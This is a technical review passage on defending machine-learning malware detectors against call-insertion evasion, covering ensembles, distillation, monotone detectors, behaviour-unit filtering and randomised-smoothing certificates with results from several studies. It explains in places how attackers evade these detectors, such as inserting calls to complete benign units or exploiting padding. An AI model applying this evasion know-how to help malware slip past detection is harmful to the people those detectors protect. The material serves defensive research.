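A defender can also train several classifiers, together called an ensemble, and let them vote on each trace. Building an ensemble does not require examples of an attack, though the defender can choose to train the members on them. Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed this defence for image classifiers after finding that an input that fools one network does not always fool others trained for the same task. On handwritten digits and small colour photographs, their ensembles were more robust than single networks and more accurate on unaltered images.

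### When models fail together

Suppose an adversarial example fools each of nine models with probability $q$, independently of the others. It wins the vote if it fools at least five, which happens with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k} q^k (1-q)^{9-k}$$

The vote is wrong 9.9% of the time if $q$ is 30%, but 90.1% of the time if $q$ is 70%, so voting makes a weak group of models even less reliable. *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020) similarly found that malware ensembles add robustness when the individual classifiers are robust enough. Its ensemble still failed against mimicry attacks, which make malware resemble benign programs, and against mixtures of several attacks.

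Real models are not independent. Nine identical networks would be no harder to fool than one, and similar networks tend to make the same mistakes. Linear models show why. Let one model score an input $x$ as $w \cdot x$ and another as $v \cdot x$, with positive scores meaning malicious. An attacker who moves the input a distance $\varepsilon$ directly against $w$ lowers the first score by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert$ and the second by

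$$\varepsilon \lVert v \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two weight vectors. If $\cos\theta$ is 0.9, the attack does 90% of the damage to the second model that an attack aimed at it would do. If the vectors are at right angles, it does none. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves a general link between similarity and transfer for linear models. In its experiments, the stronger the attack on one model, the less that model resembled whichever alternative coped best with the altered data.

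Some training methods therefore make the models differ from one another. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists several, including TRS, which keeps the models' gradients dissimilar. According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), most such methods need a lot of computation or reduce accuracy considerably. Rosenberg and colleagues used simpler ways of making their models differ.

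### Four ways to make the models differ

Each ensemble in the main study has nine members. In the regular ensemble, all nine train on the same data but start from different random weights and process the samples in a different order, so they end up slightly different.

Bagging gives each member its own training set, which the defender draws at random from the original. A program can be drawn more than once, and the new set is as large as the old one. With $n$ programs, the chance that a particular one is never drawn is

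$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 37\%$$

so each member learns from about 63% of the programs, or roughly 34,000 of the 54,000 here.

A third ensemble retrains every member on adversarial examples, in the same way as the single retrained network.

The fourth method, the subsequence ensemble, works only for sequences. Each member reads a different stretch of the trace. The first reads calls 1 to 140, the second 11 to 150, and so on to the ninth, which reportedly reads 91 to 230. Steps of ten from 1 to 91 give ten stretches, not nine, so either the researchers left one out or the ninth model reads calls 81 to 220.

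If an attacker inserts a call at position 5, only the first model reads it. The second model starts at position 11 and reads the malware's own calls, shifted by one position. If the attacker inserts a call at position 100 instead, all nine models read it, but it is the 100th call for the first model, the 90th for the second and the 80th for the third.

Rosenberg and colleagues also combined subsequences with bagging and with retraining, which makes six ensembles in total.

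### Hard and soft voting

In hard voting, each model labels the trace and the majority wins. In soft voting, the defender averages the models' scores and compares the average with the cut-off. The two rules can give different labels, as in this invented example with three models and a cut-off of 0.5.

| Trace | Model A | Model B | Model C | Hard vote | Soft vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | Malicious (2 of 3) | Benign (average 0.40) |
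| Second | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.95 | Benign (1 of 3) | Malicious (average 0.60) |

Soft voting gives confident models more influence. This helps the attacker with the first trace, where one model's confident error outweighs two narrowly correct votes, but it helps the defender with the second if model C has processed a stretch of malware that the attacker did not change.

*DeepTrust* (2025), a detector for Android malware, runs its models in a fixed sequence and checks each prediction separately instead of averaging them. Its designers argue that an attacker who can see a combined score can gradually push it down. In the main study, which reports results for soft voting, the choice of voting rule hardly mattered.

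### Results in the main study

The miss rates below again follow from accuracy and the false positive rate.

| Measure | Undefended | Regular ensemble | Subsequence ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial recall, standard white-box attack | 0% | 47.91% | 86.27% |
| Adversarial recall, black-box attack | 0.01% | 73.0% | 56.79% |
| Adversarial recall, random insertion | 77.03% | 84.54% | 85.55% |
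| Accuracy on unaltered programs | 91.81% | 92.59% | 92.27% |
| False positive rate | 0.89% | 0.81% | 0.84% |
| Miss rate | 15.5% | 14.0% | 14.6% |

Both ensembles classify unaltered programs slightly better than the single LSTM, which no other defence in the study achieves. The regular ensemble gets about 47 more of the 6,000 test programs right, nearly all of them malware. Simple averaging worked well here, although *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) describes deep networks as hard to combine because their predictions are difficult to coordinate. Rosenberg and colleagues credit the improvement to the voting itself, not to the longer stretch of trace that the subsequence models cover together. This fits the results, since the regular ensemble also improved and giving a single classifier windows of 1,000 calls had not helped.

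The subsequence ensemble does better than the regular ensemble against the white-box attack but worse against the black-box attack. If every malware author used the white-box attack, about 59% of all malware would get past the regular ensemble and 26% past the subsequence ensemble. With the black-box attack, the figures would be 37% and 52%. Against the black-box attack, the regular ensemble does almost as well as call signatures (36%) and does not need a stock of adversarial examples. The subsequence ensemble does slightly better than sequence squeezing against both attacks.

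A defender with enough computing power could run both ensembles and flag a program if either one flags it. On the same adversarial examples, recall would be at least 86.27% for the white-box attack and at least 73.0% for the black-box attack, with a false positive rate of at most 1.65%. The study doesn't include this combination, which would need eighteen networks.

Adding bagging or retraining to an ensemble barely changes its recall against white-box or black-box attacks. Without subsequences, white-box recall is 47.90% with bagging and 47.92% with retraining, and black-box recall is 73.01% and 73.02%, respectively. Recall changes just as little when they are added to the subsequence ensemble. Retraining does raise recall against random insertion to more than 99%, with or without subsequences. Rosenberg and colleagues write that all the ensembles are more accurate than the original classifier,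 but the one that combines bagging with subsequences reaches only 90.54% accuracy.

These recall figures are suspiciously close. Networks trained on different data should disagree about at least a few adversarial examples, especially since retraining makes such a difference against random insertion. The gaps of 0.01 percentage points are also too small for the test set, where one malicious program changes recall by at least 0.03 points. The researchers must have used more examples or averaged several runs, but they don't say which. Until someone repeats the experiment, the finding that bagging and retraining add nothing against gradient-based attacks is less certain than the precision of the figures suggests.

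### What could explain the reversal

Rosenberg and colleagues report the reversal without explaining it, so what follows is conjecture.

Similarity between models may explain the regular ensemble's results. Its members share the original LSTM's architecture, training data and window, so their gradients are probably similar and the white-box insertions fool many of them. The black-box attack uses a smaller substitute network of another type, a gated recurrent unit (GRU). If the researchers inserted calls only until the original LSTM's classification changed, the examples would not necessarily fool the other LSTMs.

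The subsequence ensemble is harder to explain. The researchers designed it so that a few local insertions would reach only a few of the models, but this can't be the whole reason for its high white-box recall. With evenly spaced models, only insertions in the first 40 positions escape the majority. The attack chooses positions at random, so that covers 40 of 140 positions, or about 29%. If the ensemble caught all of those examples and caught the rest as often as the regular ensemble does, its recall would be

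$$0.29 + 0.71 \times 0.479 \approx 63\%$$

and the measured figure is 86%. In a long trace, the models presumably continue with further windows, in which case all nine would read nearly every inserted call.

The change of starting point probably matters more. A model that starts ten calls later is in a different hidden state when it reaches the inserted call, so a call chosen for its effect on the original LSTM may do very little.

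Sequence squeezing and the nearest-neighbour method also do much better against white-box examples than against black-box ones. Like the subsequence ensemble, both change the network's input, while the regular ensemble changes only the network. White-box examples may therefore depend on the exact input, while black-box examples may depend on calls that look benign in many contexts. This doesn't explain why the subsequence ensemble stops fewer black-box examples than the regular ensemble.

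The researchers could test this idea with little computation by giving the white-box examples to the original LSTM again, starting from call 11 instead of call 1. If it detected most of them, a defender could get much of the protection by running one network twice, without the ensemble's ninefold increase in computation.

### Distillation and weight decay

Stokes, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested voting among malware models before the main study. In *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models*, they compared it with distillation and weight decay on 2.4 million Windows files. Their classifier takes 50,000 yes-or-no features as input rather than reading a trace in order. Each feature records whether a text string appeared in memory, whether a call occurred with a particular argument, or whether three particular calls occurred in a row.

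Distillation trains a second network to reproduce the first network's probabilities instead of the plain labels. A temperature $T$ softens these probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$. Raw scores of 4 and 0 give probabilities of 98% and 2% at $T = 1$, but 60% and 40% at $T = 10$. Training on softer targets is supposed to make the network less sensitive to small changes. Weight decay has the same aim and penalises large weights in the training objective.

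The attacker in these tests knew every parameter of every network, including all members of an ensemble, and changed one feature at a time. After 20 changes, majority voting had resisted the attack best, followed by distillation. Voting among five networks worked better than voting among three. Even with its best setting, weight decay left a network less resistant than one with no defence. Adding hidden layers made networks harder to fool.

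The most effective attacks removed signs of malware, which an insertion-only attacker can't do. Stokes and colleagues assumed that malware authors could rewrite the relevant code, but did not alter any real programs. Their summary results also stop at 20 changes, and a real attacker could make more.

Distillation may work partly because of gradient masking, in which gradients become too small to guide an attack even though inputs that fool the network still exist. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) repeated an earlier distillation experiment on static malware features, obtained much better results than the original, and attributed them to gradient masking. After training, the defender sets the temperature back to 1. Raw scores of 40 and 0, which give 98% and 2% at $T = 10$, then give almost exactly 100%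 and 0%, so small changes to the input hardly affect the output. An attacker can avoid this problem by computing gradients from the raw scores.

### Combining static and dynamic detectors

Models are less likely to fail together if they use different evidence. For example, adding data to a program file should not change what the program does, so a detector based on behaviour should still recognise the program.

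*SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a pipeline that checks a file against hand-written signatures, then runs two static models, and then Nebula, the transformer that reads behaviour logs. Any stage can raise the alarm, so an attacker has to get past all of them, whereas beating a majority vote only requires fooling most of the models. However, any stage can also raise a false alarm.

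The researchers inserted pieces of benign programs into malware until 388 files evaded the stronger static model. The pipeline had caught all 388 originals, and it caught 86% of the altered versions. It caught 76% without Nebula and 71% without the signatures. The signatures helped partly by accident, because some of the inserted material matched their patterns. A model that an attack barely affects may still add little protection. Nebula's own detection rate fell only from 47% to 45%, but it had missed more than half of the original files, often because the emulator that runs the programs failed.

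Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion more recently in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026). They built a pipeline called OBELISK and attacked it with 700 malware samples, varying how much the attacker knew. In the standard version, signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker didn't know the signatures, but only about 25% when the attacker did. The behaviour model helped little, and only when trained on all 67,611 available reports.

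Faster versions of OBELISK let the static model clear a file on its own if its confidence is high enough, so an attacker who can make it confident that malware is safe avoids the behaviour model entirely. In the version that was fastest to train, the behaviour model was trained on only 3,373 reports, selected because the static model had low confidence on those files. It stopped almost none of the attacks that had got past the earlier stages. All the attacks altered program files and none targeted the behaviour model, so Ponte and colleagues expect their results to overstate robustness against attackers who also change what the malware does when it runs.

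## Patterns that survive inserted calls

After an insertion-only attack, malware still makes all its original calls in their original order. The classifier fails to detect the malware either because it counts the inserted calls as evidence of a benign program or because they separate calls that it recognises only when they are close together. A defender can avoid both problems by scoring a trace only on malicious patterns and allowing other calls between the parts of a pattern.

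### Why inserted calls cannot lower the score

A pattern $p$ is a subsequence of a trace $x$, written $p \sqsubseteq x$, if all its calls occur in $x$ in the same order, however many other calls lie between them. If a trace contains open, read and close in that order, it still does after any insertion:

$$p \sqsubseteq x \;\Rightarrow\; p \sqsubseteq x \oplus r$$

Runs of consecutive calls, such as the five-call signatures in the main study, don't survive insertion, because one extra call in the middle breaks the run.

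Suppose a detector adds up a weight $w_p$ for every malicious pattern it finds:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_p w_p\,[p \sqsubseteq x], \qquad w_p \ge 0$$

The bracket is 1 if the pattern occurs and 0 if it doesn't. An insertion can change a bracket from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0, so $s(x \oplus r) \ge s(x)$. A score with this property is called monotone. Any malware that the detector flags before the attack therefore stays flagged, no matter how many calls the attacker inserts, even if the attacker knows every pattern and weight.

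For example, a detector might give 2 points for the pattern NtReadFile, CryptEncrypt, NtWriteFile, which ransomware uses to encrypt a file, and flag any trace with at least 1.5 points. Inserting calls cannot bring a trace with this pattern below 2 points. The defender might then subtract a point for the pattern GetCursorPos, DrawTextExW, because ordinary interactive programs make those calls. This could reduce false alarms, but even one negative weight removes the guarantee, because an attacker can now insert the two calls and lower the score to 1.

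The guarantee also depends on matching patterns across the whole trace. If the detector cuts the trace into windows of 140 calls, insertions can push the end of a pattern into the next window. But in a trace of 100,000 calls, almost any short pattern of common calls will occur somewhere, whether the program is malicious or not. Limiting the gaps within a pattern would make it more informative, but an attacker could insert calls until the gaps exceed the limit. A safer option is to require that open, read and close all refer to the same file, which no insertion can undo. The detector would then need the calls' arguments, which the main study discards.

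Non-negative weights alone would not make an LSTM monotone. At each call, the forget gate multiplies the old cell state by a number below 1. If that number is 0.9, twenty inserted calls that add nothing to the cell state still reduce it to about 12% of its original value ($0.9^{20}$).

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves the general form of the argument. If an attacker's changes can only raise a detector's features, and the score never falls when a feature rises, no number of such changes will let detected malware evade the detector. A call's count is a suitable feature against insertions, but its share of all calls is not, because inserting other calls lowers that share.

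They also prove a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. But their proof constructs the transformation from the scores of a detector that is already robust, so a defender can't use it to find good features in the first place.

Replacing one call with an equivalent needs separate treatment. If an attacker replaces CreateFile with CreateFileEx, the count of CreateFile falls by 1 and the count of CreateFileEx rises by 1. Their sum stays the same, so a detector can safely use the sum, much as sequence squeezing gives similar calls one name. Gimenez and colleagues propose a network called ERDALT that learns such combinations from examples of attacks, so it protects only against the kinds of change in those examples.

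### How to build a monotone detector

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, set every negative weight to zero after each training step. Features typical of benign files end up with a weight of zero, so they can influence the detection threshold but not the score of an individual file. They tested this on two detectors that read the raw bytes of Windows programs. Appending bytes to malware evaded the first, MalConv, in 95.4% of cases before the change and in 0.6% after it. The second detector adds up weights for six-byte sequences. Inserting the 41 most benign sequences always evaded the original version but never evaded the non-negative one.

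The 0.6% came from an oversight in handling the padding symbol that MalConv uses to fill short files up to a fixed length. Malware files in the training data were probably shorter on average, so the network learned to treat padding as slightly malicious. The appended bytes replaced some of the padding and so removed evidence of malware. The main study also pads short API traces, so a monotone version of its classifier would have to give the padding symbol no weight.

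Fleshman and colleagues argue that constraining only the last layer to non-negative weights is enough if its inputs are also non-negative, although they constrained every layer in practice. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) tested a network with only its last layer constrained, and a white-box attack evaded it every time. An added feature can reduce a value in an earlier layer, so the last layer receives less evidence of malware even though none of its weights are negative.

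Their own detector, MalSets, avoids this by taking maximums. A small network turns each feature $e$ of an Android app, such as a permission or an API call named in the code, into a list of values $\phi_j(e)$. For each position $j$ in the list, the detector keeps only the largest value found in the app's feature set $S$:

$$r_j = \max_{e \in S} \phi_j(e)$$

Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it. The network that computes $\phi_j$ can therefore have weights of either sign, and only the final step, which combines the maximums, needs non-negative weights. Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets with five attacks that insert up to 100 pieces of benign code, including a white-box attack. None of the attacks succeeded against any malware that MalSets had detected.

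MalSets and the detectors that Fleshman and colleagues tested read program files. The monotone detector closest to an API-call classifier comes from *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) and was trained on 2.9 million logs of running programs. It looks for groups of events that share arguments, such as several operations on the same file, and ignores the order of events. It uses maximums and non-negative weights, so new lines in a log cannot lower the score.

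This makes the detector useful while a program is still running, because it can stop the program as soon as the score crosses the threshold. In one ransomware log, the score crossed it after about 350 events, early enough to save the remaining files. When the researchers used an ordinary network's highest score at any point in each log, it separated malware from benign programs about as well as guessing. They did not attack the monotone version, so its resistance to insertions rests on the mathematical argument.

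### The cost in accuracy

Monotone detectors miss more unaltered malware. They cannot use benign patterns to clear a program, so a defender has to set the threshold higher to avoid false alarms. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) measures this drop in detection for boosted decision trees, using 1.1 million Windows programs. The table compares its result with those of the other studies.

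| Detector | Measure on unaltered programs | Unconstrained | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv (Fleshman and colleagues) | Malware detected | 97.2% | 88.8% |
| Six-byte sequences (Fleshman and colleagues) | Malware detected | 98.7% | 88.5% |
| Boosted trees (Incer and colleagues) | Malware detected at about 1% false positives | 74.6% | 61.9% |
| Execution logs (Chistyakov and colleagues) | AUC, best monotone version | 0.999998 | 0.993811 |
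| MalSets (Herzog and colleagues) | F1 | 48.1% | 38.4% |

AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen piece of malware above a randomly chosen benign program. The monotone log detector puts about 0.6% of such pairs in the wrong order, compared with 0.0002% for the unconstrained one. The relative difference is large, but AUC doesn't measure how much malware either detector would catch at an acceptable false positive rate.

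The monotone constraint accounts for only part of the drop of almost 13 percentage points for boosted trees. Incer and colleagues also removed 5 of the 13 feature categories because attackers could easily change them in both directions. One of these was runs of consecutive API calls, which inserted calls would disrupt. Subsequences would have met their requirement and kept some information about order, although short ones might not have distinguished malware well.

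If some benign program does everything that a piece of malware does, any monotone detector must score the benign program at least as high, so it cannot flag the malware without also raising a false alarm. In Herzog and colleagues' data, this applied to 32% of malware when detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 features, and to 3% when they used every feature in the app. An API-call detector that ignores arguments would probably face more of this overlap than one that uses them.

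A defender can recover most of the lost accuracy by running an ordinary detector alongside the monotone one and flagging any program that either detects. Incer and colleagues caught 73% of malware this way at a 1% false positive rate, almost as much as with the ordinary detector alone. The monotone detector caught 56% of the malware, and an attacker cannot hide those programs by adding features. Only the ordinary detector caught the other 17%, so an attacker could still disguise those programs.

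Regular retraining is an alternative if analysts can label altered malware. Herzog and colleagues simulated analysts who labelled the 400 apps with the least certain classifications each month while an attacker altered all new malware. The unconstrained version of MalSets recovered to an F1 of 36.7%, close to the monotone version's 38.4%. But when the attacker also got the malware classified as benign with high confidence, so that analysts were less likely to see it, the unconstrained version reached 30.3%.

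Monotone detectors remain vulnerable to other attacks. As Microsoft notes in its explanation of these models, an attacker has to remove malicious features to evade one. This is harder than adding benign features but sometimes possible. Herzog and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can influence the training data could teach the detector to ignore malicious features by adding them to benign programs.

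### Filtering a trace with behaviour units

In *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach*, Zhan, Tan and colleagues first remove every call that doesn't belong to a known pattern, then classify the rest with a transformer. Each pattern, which they call a behaviour unit, is a group of calls with a common purpose, such as open, read and close for reading a file.

The candidate patterns are runs of at least three consecutive calls from unaltered traces, both benign and malicious. A window of 140 calls contains 1,076 runs of 3 to 10 calls.

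To rank the candidates, the researchers use shapelets, a technique for classifying time series. A shapelet is a short stretch of data, and its distance from the closest matching stretch of a series helps predict the series' class. The model learns the shapelets and their weights together, and scores trace $i$ as

$$\hat{y}_i = w_0 + \sum_j w_j d_{i,j}$$

where $d_{i,j}$ is the distance from shapelet $j$ to its best match in the trace. The researchers then run each candidate $W$ through the trained model and calculate

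$$\xi = y - \hat{y}(W)$$

where $y$ is 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. They keep the candidates with $\xi$ closest to zero and drop near-duplicates.

Taken literally, this formula ranks some candidates badly because $\hat{y}$ is a raw score, not a probability. A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, so a benign candidate gets a perfect $\xi$ of 0 when the model is undecided about it. A malicious candidate with a raw score of 5 has a probability of 99.3%, but its $\xi$ is −4. An implementation should convert the score to a probability before comparing it with the label.

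To filter a new trace, the system finds the longest common subsequence of the trace and each unit. For the first $i$ calls of the unit $u$ and the first $j$ calls of the trace $x$, its length is

$$M(i,j) = \begin{cases} M(i-1,j-1) + 1 & \text{if } u_i = x_j \\ \max\{M(i-1,j),\, M(i,j-1)\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $M = 0$ when either is empty. A unit counts as present only if this length equals the length of the unit, which means that the trace contains all its calls in order. The system keeps the calls that belong to a unit and deletes the others.

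The paper gives a small example in which letters stand for calls. The trace is D, E, B, G, E, C, H, A, and there are three known units.

| Unit | Positions in the trace | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| D, C, H | 1, 6, 7 | Yes |
| B, G, A | 3, 4, 8 | Yes |
| D, F | 1, none | No |

The filtered trace is D, B, G, C, H, A. Both Es are gone, and an attacker who inserts more of them achieves nothing.

But if the attacker inserts an F anywhere after D, the third unit is complete and F stays in the filtered trace. Inserting a C straight after D gives the unit D, C, H two possible matches, and if the system uses the inserted C, the filtered trace becomes D, C, B, G, H, A. An attacker therefore can't remove a unit but can add one or change the order in which calls appear.

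The candidates include runs from benign programs, so some of the units an attacker can add may look benign to the classifier. The system therefore lacks the guarantee of a monotone detector.

The classifier uses one transformer encoder to turn the calls in each unit into a vector for that unit. It then joins this vector to the embeddings of the unit's calls and passes the whole filtered sequence through further encoders, which can use both the content of the units and their order.

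### Results on Android and Linux traces

The main test uses AndroCT, a collection of API traces from Android apps, and classifies windows of calls. The researchers trained SeqGAN on benign traces from half of the data to generate fragments that resemble normal behaviour. They trained the classifiers on the other half and inserted the fragments at random positions in malicious windows from that half, at rates from 5% to 40%.

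F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of malicious windows the system flags) and precision (the share of flagged windows that are malicious). "Filtered" means the researchers removed calls outside behaviour units before running an ordinary classifier.

| System | F1, 5% inserted | F1, 40% inserted | Recall, 40% | Precision, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, undefended | 0.961 | 0.753 | 0.607 | 0.990 |
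| Transformer, undefended | 0.968 | 0.822 | 0.702 | 0.992 |
| Sequence squeezing | 0.964 | 0.826 | 0.719 | 0.971 |
| Defense Sequence-GAN | 0.944 | 0.826 | 0.717 | 0.975 |
| Adversarial retraining | 0.964 | 0.850 | 0.771 | 0.947 |
| LSTM, filtered | 0.961 | 0.870 | 0.813 | 0.936 |
| Transformer, filtered | 0.968 | 0.892 | 0.854 | 0.933 |
| GuardOL | 0.933 | 0.911 | 0.895 | 0.927 |
| Behaviour units, full system | 0.971 | 0.923 | 0.902 | 0.944 |

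The full system has the highest F1 at both rates. On unaltered windows, however, its recall is 0.968 against 0.992 for the undefended LSTM, so it misses four times as much malware. Its precision on those windows is higher, at 0.999 against 0.982.

The filter seems to provide most of the protection. At 40% insertion, filtering raises the LSTM's F1 by 11.7 percentage points and the ordinary transformer's by 7.0. The full system adds another 3.1 points to the filtered transformer's F1. The unit vectors helped least under the heaviest attack. When the researchers removed them from their own model, F1 fell by 3.1 points at 20% insertion but by only 0.8 points at 40%.

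GuardOL's result also suggests that selecting the right calls matters more than modelling their order. GuardOL feeds a simple neural network the counts of certain critical calls, ignoring their order. It still beats both filtered sequence models at 40% insertion and comes within 1.2 points of the full system. However, the researchers gave GuardOL the critical calls that their own method had found, so the result is not independent evidence for GuardOL's way of selecting calls.

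They repeated the test on ADFA-LD, a collection of Linux system-call traces, and the full system again had the highest F1 of the defences compared. Its F1 fell by 10.38% as insertion rose from 5% to 40%, about twice the drop on AndroCT. The paper claims that its system lost less than any other defence on both datasets, but its own AndroCT figures show that GuardOL lost 2.2 points and the full system 4.8.

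The attack changes only malicious windows, so false alarms on benign windows should stay constant at every insertion rate. But the precision and recall figures imply about 0.1 false alarms per 100 malicious windows with no insertion, 1.6 at 30%, 6.2 at 35% and 5.4 at 40%. The researchers may have retrained the model, changed its threshold or used different benign windows for different rates. If they lowered the threshold for the heavier attacks, part of the system's high recall came from accepting more false alarms.

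The attack was weak because it used neither gradients nor the classifier's scores to choose fragments or positions, although the paper's threat model lets the attacker query the classifier. In the main study, sequence squeezing stopped nearly all random insertions but only about half of the black-box attacks, so good results against random insertion are weak evidence that a defence will stop attacks that target a classifier. The researchers also didn't try to attack the filter, for instance by inserting complete benign units.

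Ordinary changes in software reduced the system's performance more than these insertions did. Its F1 averaged 0.719 when the researchers trained it on traces from 2013 and tested it on apps from the next four years. This was slightly better than the 0.691 of DroidSpan, a detector designed to cope with such changes in Android apps. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table because the test classified whole apps and flagged an app if any of its windows looked malicious.

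A defender could combine the two approaches by keeping only units typical of malware and adding up non-negative weights for those that occur anywhere in the trace. Insertions could then never lower the score, but the detector would lose the benign evidence and most of the information about order that the transformer uses. GuardOL's result suggests that losing the order might reduce detection performance only slightly, while the results for monotone detectors suggest that losing the benign evidence would reduce it more.

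## Guarantees from random deletion and formal bounds

Inserting calls, however many, cannot hide malware that a monotone detector already catches, but such a detector cannot use evidence that a program is benign. Other methods allow an ordinary neural network to use that evidence, but their guarantees cover only a limited number of changes.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter a classifier's label for a given input. If $N_k(x)$ is the set of all traces within $k$ edits of $x$, a certificate with radius $k$ states that

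$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in N_k(x)$$

Surviving a test doesn't prove that a defence will withstand stronger attacks, which often follow. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) notes that months before a 2018 machine-learning conference took place, researchers defeated the defences in six of nine defence papers accepted for it, and thirteen more defences soon afterwards.

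Checking every possible altered input would also prove robustness, but there are far too many. A trace of 140 calls has more than $10^{25}$ versions with six inserted calls.

A certificate proves only that small changes to an input won't change its label, so malware that the classifier labels benign can still be certified. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the system both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius.

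### Voting on randomly shortened traces

Randomised smoothing can provide certificates for almost any classifier. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of an input, has the classifier label each one, and returns the most common label. For images, the defender usually adds noise to every pixel, which gives a guarantee based on straight-line distance. Rosenberg and colleagues considered this kind of guarantee unsuitable for sequences.

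Huang and colleagues' method, RS-Del, obtains a guarantee for edit distance by deleting each element of the sequence independently with probability $p$ and keeping the rest in order. With $p = 0.9$, a trace of 1,000 calls produces copies of about 100 calls each. Networks trained on complete sequences usually do badly on such fragments, so the defender trains the classifier on randomly shortened sequences from the start.

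The guarantee against inserted calls takes only a few steps to derive. Let $v(x)$ be the share of all random copies of a trace $x$ that the classifier labels malicious, and suppose an attacker inserts $k$ calls. In a random copy of the altered trace, each inserted call disappears with probability $p$, so all $k$ disappear with probability $p^k$. What remains is then a random copy of the original trace, which the classifier labels malicious with probability $v(x)$. In the worst case, every copy that still contains an inserted call looks benign. The malicious share of the vote is therefore at least

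$$v(x \oplus r) \ge p^k \, v(x)$$

This holds whatever calls the attacker chooses and wherever they go, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. With a majority vote, the malicious label is safe as long as

$$k < \frac{\ln(2v)}{\ln(1/p)}$$

If $v$ is 0.99 and $p$ is 0.9, the limit is 6.48, so the certificate covers six insertions. After six insertions, at least 52.6% of the votes are still for malicious, but a seventh could reduce that share to 47.4%. The certificate would still cover only six if the vote were unanimous, because the limit depends mainly on how much the defender deletes.

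The attacks in the main study are allowed to add as many as 93 calls to a window. A guarantee against that many added calls requires a deletion probability $p$ of about 0.993, which leaves about one call in 140, too few for any classifier to recognise malware reliably.

Longer traces leave more to work with. At the same $p$, a trace of 100,000 calls still produces copies of about 730 calls, though 93 insertions are then less than 0.1% of the trace. For a trace of $n$ calls and $v$ at 0.99, the average length of a copy is roughly

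$$n(1-p) \approx 0.68 \, \frac{n}{k}$$

The defender must therefore keep no more than about 68 calls in each copy to cover insertions equal to 1% of a trace, however long the trace is. The random attack in the main study lengthens a trace by half, so covering it would limit each copy to one or two calls.

The gradient-based attacks added about two calls to a trace, well within the six that $p = 0.9$ covers, but an attacker facing the smoothed classifier would add more.

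### Fixed windows and the published formula

The derivation assumes that the classifier reads the whole trace. In a window of 140 calls, every insertion pushes an original call out at the end, so removing the inserted calls no longer restores a random copy of the original window. A more general theorem in the paper covers this case and gives a malicious share of at least

$$v - 1 + p^k$$

With $v = 0.99$ and $p = 0.9$, this also covers six insertions. However, $k$ now includes calls inserted in earlier windows, since they shift the later windows. Each copy of a window would contain only 14 calls on average. A sandbox that stops recording after two minutes creates a similar problem at the end of the trace, because inserted calls may push some original calls past the time limit.

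The simpler bound for whole traces agrees with the paper's own certificate. Huang and colleagues count the edits needed to turn the altered sequence back into the original. If these are $d$ deletions, $i$ insertions and $s$ substitutions, the share of the vote for the original label is at least

$$p^{\,d-i}\left(v - 1 + p^{\,s+i}\right)$$

Undoing $k$ insertions takes $k$ deletions, so $d = k$, the other two counts are zero, and the expression becomes $p^k v$.

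The paper's certified radii are easy to misread because they count edits in the opposite direction from the attack. The radius for an attack that inserts calls is listed under deletions, and it is six in this example. The entry for insertions is 37, but an attacker who inserted 37 calls could reduce the malicious vote to about 2%.

The minimum share is also $v - 1 + p^k$ for any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. The example therefore covers six edits of any kind, including the removals that a monotone detector cannot defend against.

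### Estimating the vote from a sample

A trace of $n$ calls has $2^n$ possible deletion patterns, so the defender has to estimate $v$ from a sample. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 random copies to choose the label. They then draw 4,000 new copies and calculate a lower bound on the winning label's share with 95% confidence, so each certificate has at most a 5% chance of relying on an overestimate. If the bound falls below the voting threshold, the system gives no answer.

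If the classifier labels 3,960 of the 4,000 copies malicious, the lower bound is about 98.7%, which still covers six insertions at $p = 0.9$.

Chance also affects the label of an altered trace. If six insertions reduced the true malicious share to 52.6%, a sample of 1,000 copies would show a benign majority about 5% of the time. A defender can allow for this by using more copies or relying on a slightly smaller radius.

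### Results on malware files

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on the raw-byte detector MalConv, using two collections of Windows programs: Sleipnir2, from public sources, and VTFeed, from two weeks of submissions to VirusTotal. They adjusted each detector to a false positive rate of 0.5%.

| Dataset | Bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | None (undefended) | 98.9% | None |
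| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | None (undefended) | 98.9% | None |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

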